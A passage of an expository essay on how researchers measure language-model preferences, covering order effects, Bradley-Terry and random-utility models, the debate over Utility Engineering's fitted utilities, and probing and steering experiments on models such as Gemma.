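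Answers from the same run would be even more informative. Suppose again that coffee beats tea in 40% of answers and tea beats juice in 40%. If each run follows one of two opposite rankings, every run will show both results or neither, whereas if the model makes each comparison with fresh noise, the two results will occur together only by chance.

| Results in one run | Two opposite rankings | Fresh noise each time |
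|---|---|---|
| Coffee beats tea and tea beats juice | 40% | 16% |
| Only one of the two | 0% | 48% |
| Neither | 60% | 36% |

Asking both questions in one conversation would make the test unreliable, because the model could make its second answer fit its first. A researcher could show the model all three drinks, let it write a reasoning trace, and ask each question in a separate copy of that conversation. Each copy would include anything the model had decided in the trace, but not its answer to the other question. This would not rule out the explanation based on several dimensions. Testing that explanation would require options that differ in one feature at a time.

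### Missing lower weights

Greedy answers preserve only the order of the weights. Suppose one model gives "tea" a weight of 4 and three other options weights of 3, 2 and 1, while a second model gives "tea" a weight of 1,000 and the other options the same weights as the first. Both models answer "tea" every time. If the researcher removes the chosen option each time and asks again, both models produce the same ranking, which doesn't show how far apart the weights are.

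Truncated sampling preserves a little more information about the weights. Suppose a model chooses among tea, coffee, juice and water, the sampler keeps only the two most probable drinks, and the answers split 57 to 43 between tea and coffee. The weights of tea and coffee are then in a ratio of about 4 to 3, but juice and water could each have any weight from 0 to 3 on that scale. Tea's original probability could therefore be anywhere from 31% (4/13) to 57% (4/7). The researcher could ask the model to choose between juice and water alone, but their odds often change when the other options are removed.

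Small errors in measuring a near-certain preference can also cause large errors in the preferences predicted from it. If tea and juice each beat coffee 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split between tea and juice. If tea actually beats coffee 99.9% of the time, the model predicts that tea beats juice 91% of the time. A hundred answers per pair aren't enough to reliably distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Xu and Kankanhalli show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that this sensitivity arises generally in Plackett-Luce models when some preferences are close to 0 or 1.

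### The label and the option

When a model answers with a letter, the letter's logit depends on the option's content, its place in the list, the letter itself and the form of the question. The logit of an ordinary word also combines several factors. In a yes/no question, "no" is a verdict, a particular word and the last option printed, as Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*. Huang varied these factors separately and attributes the models' bias on moral dilemmas to order and wording rather than to a change in moral judgment.

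Position effects can change direction with the form of the question. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were small for most models, but GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view freely. It leaned towards the last-listed option by 12.9 points in forced choices and by 23.3 points in yes/no questions. A correction calculated from the free restatements would therefore have made the bias worse in the other two formats.

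Whether the data can separate an order effect from the options' scores depends on the design. *DIAL* (2026) adds a term b for the order effect to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}} + b$$

The paper shows that the order effect b can be separated from the scores exactly when no set of scores could reproduce the effect of the listing order. If a researcher always lists tea before coffee and tea wins with log-odds of 1, the cause could be a score difference of 1, an order effect of 1 or any combination that adds up to 1. Suppose the researcher also lists coffee before juice and tea before juice, and again finds log-odds of 1 for the first-listed drink each time. Without an order effect, the log-odds for tea over juice would be 2. The only solution is an order effect of 1 and equal scores for all three drinks, so the apparently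 perfect ranking of tea, coffee and juice is entirely due to order. But this calculation depends on the Bradley-Terry model being exactly right, so it is safer to show each pair in both orders.

### Are logits utilities?

Buchanan and Foster argue that language models remove an old difficulty in economics, which is that economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices and an assumption about noise. In a language model, they say, the utility is the logit, which a researcher can read directly. Their proof uses the fact that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the logits and choosing the largest, which is the standard form of a random utility model.

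The equivalence is exact, but it holds for every softmax. After the words "The capital of France is", the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" also have an exact random-utility form, but this doesn't show that the model prefers Paris. Any set of positive probabilities has such a form, since one can set each utility to ln P(i). Even a fair die has one, with six equal utilities. Because the form always exists, it isn't evidence that the network stores a value for each option and chooses by comparing those values.

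Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that their axioms of rational choice don't follow from the architecture, and they test them. Passing those tests would justify calling the logits utilities, but the results were mixed, since irrelevant third options and changes of position altered the odds. A researcher directly reads only u_i(x), the logit of a label in one prompt, and has to infer any value for tea that holds across prompts.

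Logits are the end result of a network's calculation, and different calculations could produce the same logits. When asked to choose a drink, one network might compute a value for each option and compare them, while another might have learned from its training text that "tea" usually follows this kind of question. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a study of choices between tasks, similarly cautions that a model's answers could come from algorithms unrelated to preferences as people understand them.

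### The dispute over order effects

These problems are central to the argument over *Utility Engineering*. Critics pointed out that for some pairs, the order of the options influenced the answer more than their content did. They concluded that the study hadn't measured preferences, or had measured only weak ones. A forced choice also produces an answer when the model would otherwise reject the question. Critics therefore doubted that the exchange rates reported in the study, such as GPT-4o's ten American lives for one Japanese life, are strong evidence of what the model would do or advise in a real case.

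Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that order effects reflect indifference in some models. Someone who has to pick one of two options but doesn't care which might always say "A". Averaging over both orders then gives 50% for each option, which correctly describes indifference. Other defenders treated order effects as noise that the Thurstone model already allows for.

If order effects express indifference, they should disappear when one option is clearly better, and the model should mostly answer "no preference" when allowed to. A large fixed bonus for the first option would instead hide real preferences, since an option's share of choices pooled across both orders can be close to 50% even when the model prefers one of the options. Order effects differ from noise because they are systematic and the experimenter knows when they occur. Averaging them away can preserve the ranking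 of the options while distorting the distances between them.

The critics' conclusion doesn't follow either, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) illustrates. Five models each judged 1,345 pairs of responses that did well on different criteria, under rules against simply counting which response won more of them. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and clearly favoured the same response both times in only 4.6% to 13.1% of pairs. In the rest, it chose the response in the same position both times or gave a clear verdict in at most one order. Yet all 577 stable verdicts favoured the response that won more criteria.

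Mistral Small 24B had no stable verdicts. When the majority winner was labelled A, the model picked it 119 times in the original order and 129 times, on different pairs, after the swap. Its verdicts depended on both content and position, so a researcher who looked only for stable choices would have missed the influence of content.

A consistent ranking is weaker support for the defenders than it seems. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fits and found an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the fitted utilities and the number of people or animals each outcome saved. A model can get this result just by recognising that 600 is more than 500. The study also counted each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option, so a model that refused every question about a pair would look exactly indifferent between the two options.

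The paper found that these preferences failed to work as incentives. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes the same kind of test, in which models that had shown coherent preferences competed with preferred outcomes as incentives. The critics' main concern is whether the fitted utilities influence anything beyond the answers to similar questions, and such tests address this better than another consistency check would.

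### Weak and strong preferences

In *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, Nottingham quotes the researcher Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong and weak preferences. Strong preferences persist under reasonable changes to context, wording and framing. Weak preferences are statistical tendencies that appear in the average over many trials but flip when conditions change.

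This kind of strength differs from a large gap between logits. Two models with the same average can have opposite combinations of the two (the figures are the percentage of answers that choose tea):

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain but unstable | 99 | 99 | 99 | 3 | 75 |
| Mild but stable | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The first model is more decisive in every wording, but only the second has a strong preference in Paleka's sense. The average alone doesn't distinguish them.

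Nottingham doubts that utility functions are a helpful way to think about language models, partly because the models' output is random and partly because it depends so much on the preceding text. Randomness alone is a poor reason, since random utility models are designed to describe it. Dependence on context is a better reason because, if the value of an option such as tea has to change with every prompt, the utility function only restates the model's choices.

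Some evidence suggests that many measured preferences are weak. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on trade-offs and analysed 48 combinations of model and type of trade-off. Only four combinations (8.3%) showed meaningful coherence, and 26 (54.2%) showed no detectable preference structure. *Utility Engineering*, by contrast, found near-perfect consistency, though the two studies used different questions and standards of coherence.

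Letting models decline to choose can help separate the two kinds. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with the choices they made in context. Letting the models answer "neutral" or abstain when stating their values filtered out weak signals and substantially improved the rank correlation between stated values and choices. Forcing an answer had apparently made the models seem to have preferences where they had little or none.

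### Predicting choices from activations

Researchers can test whether a network represents an option's value by examining its internal state. They usually use a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state at one layer, fitted to predict some quantity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the best probes explained the choices between pairs of outcomes almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Part of this improvement with size could come from picking the best layer, since larger models usually have more layers to pick from.

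Gilg and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B which of two tasks they would complete, and fitted utilities to each model's answers. They then trained a probe to predict those utilities from the model's internal state after it had read a single task, so the state couldn't contain the result of a comparison. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the training data included no tasks on the same topic as the test tasks, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

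A probe could predict a model's choices by recognising what a task is about. If a model avoids harmful requests, a probe that detects harm will predict its choices even if the model never represents how much it favours a task. Gilg and colleagues tested for this by changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. In Gemma's default persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below benign ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored them 1.15 points above. A probe on a separate model that only encodes text still scored harmful tasks lower. This suggests that the Gemma probe follows something closer to evaluation than to subject matter.

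Even if a detector can predict a value from the network's internal state, the network may not use that information. Suppose one number in the state is the value plus noise, and a second number is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first and recovers the value exactly. Adding the detector's direction to the state changes both numbers by equal amounts, but if later layers use only the first, the change to the second has no effect.

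Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the directions that best detect a concept in a model usually differ from those that best change its behaviour. They tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding side effects on unrelated text constant. The best directions for detection and intervention lay in different parts of the range in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Those for intervention were closer to the difference between the average states of the two classes. The study didn't test option values, but the same reasoning applies to any probe.

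### Changing choices from the inside

Changing the model's internal state gives more direct evidence. Gilg and colleagues added their probe's direction to Gemma's internal state at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. As they varied the strength across its full range, the share of answers choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. They showed each pair in both orders, and random directions of the same size had no effect. They chose the final range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

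The change from 1% to 99% is about 9.2 nats in log-odds. *Why Steering Works* (2026) finds that log-odds change roughly in proportion to the strength of steering until it pushes the network too far from its normal states. Adding 2 nats would therefore raise an option's share from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. Changes in choice shares thus exaggerate the effect of steering on pairs that start near even.

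An intervention may also change how strongly a model prefers some options over others, rather than which ones it prefers. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether models write "men and women" or "women and men". Moving the internal state along one direction mainly changed how strongly a model favoured its usual order, and didn't push every phrase towards one fixed order. From outputs alone, this would be hard to distinguish from a change of temperature.

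Several of Gilg and colleagues' own results limit what the steering shows:

- On Qwen, the probe predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.946 at the layer they tested, but steering changed the choice share by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make this method less effective.
- Removing the direction from Gemma's state left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. Gemma can evidently choose without it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that many directions share the work, but also that removing one of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to matter. The second explanation is doubtful, because removing random directions changed between 4% and 25% of the choices.
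- The direction also separates true statements from false ones and can override refusals. It may represent a general sense of approval rather than a value specific to choosing tasks.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for the choice itself inside Gemma. They copied the model's state at the end of one prompt into a second prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. In one set of prompts, this reversed 84% of the choices. It still reversed 31% when they replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, so part of the copied signal must encode which slot to pick, regardless of the task in it.

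They attribute the remaining effect to a signal for the preferred task. That is less certain, because the task chosen in the donor prompt is in the other slot of the second prompt, so a signal for the task and a signal for the slot would push the choice in opposite directions. Copying the state at layer 35 or later almost never changed the choice, although a probe could still read the preference there.

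All of these task-choice experiments gave the model two tasks at a time. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on utilities fitted to choices between pairs, then tested it by changing such choices. None of these studies changed the internal value of one option in a menu of four and measured whether the odds among the other three stayed the same. That experiment would directly test whether graded values inside the network produce each option's share of choices in a larger menu.
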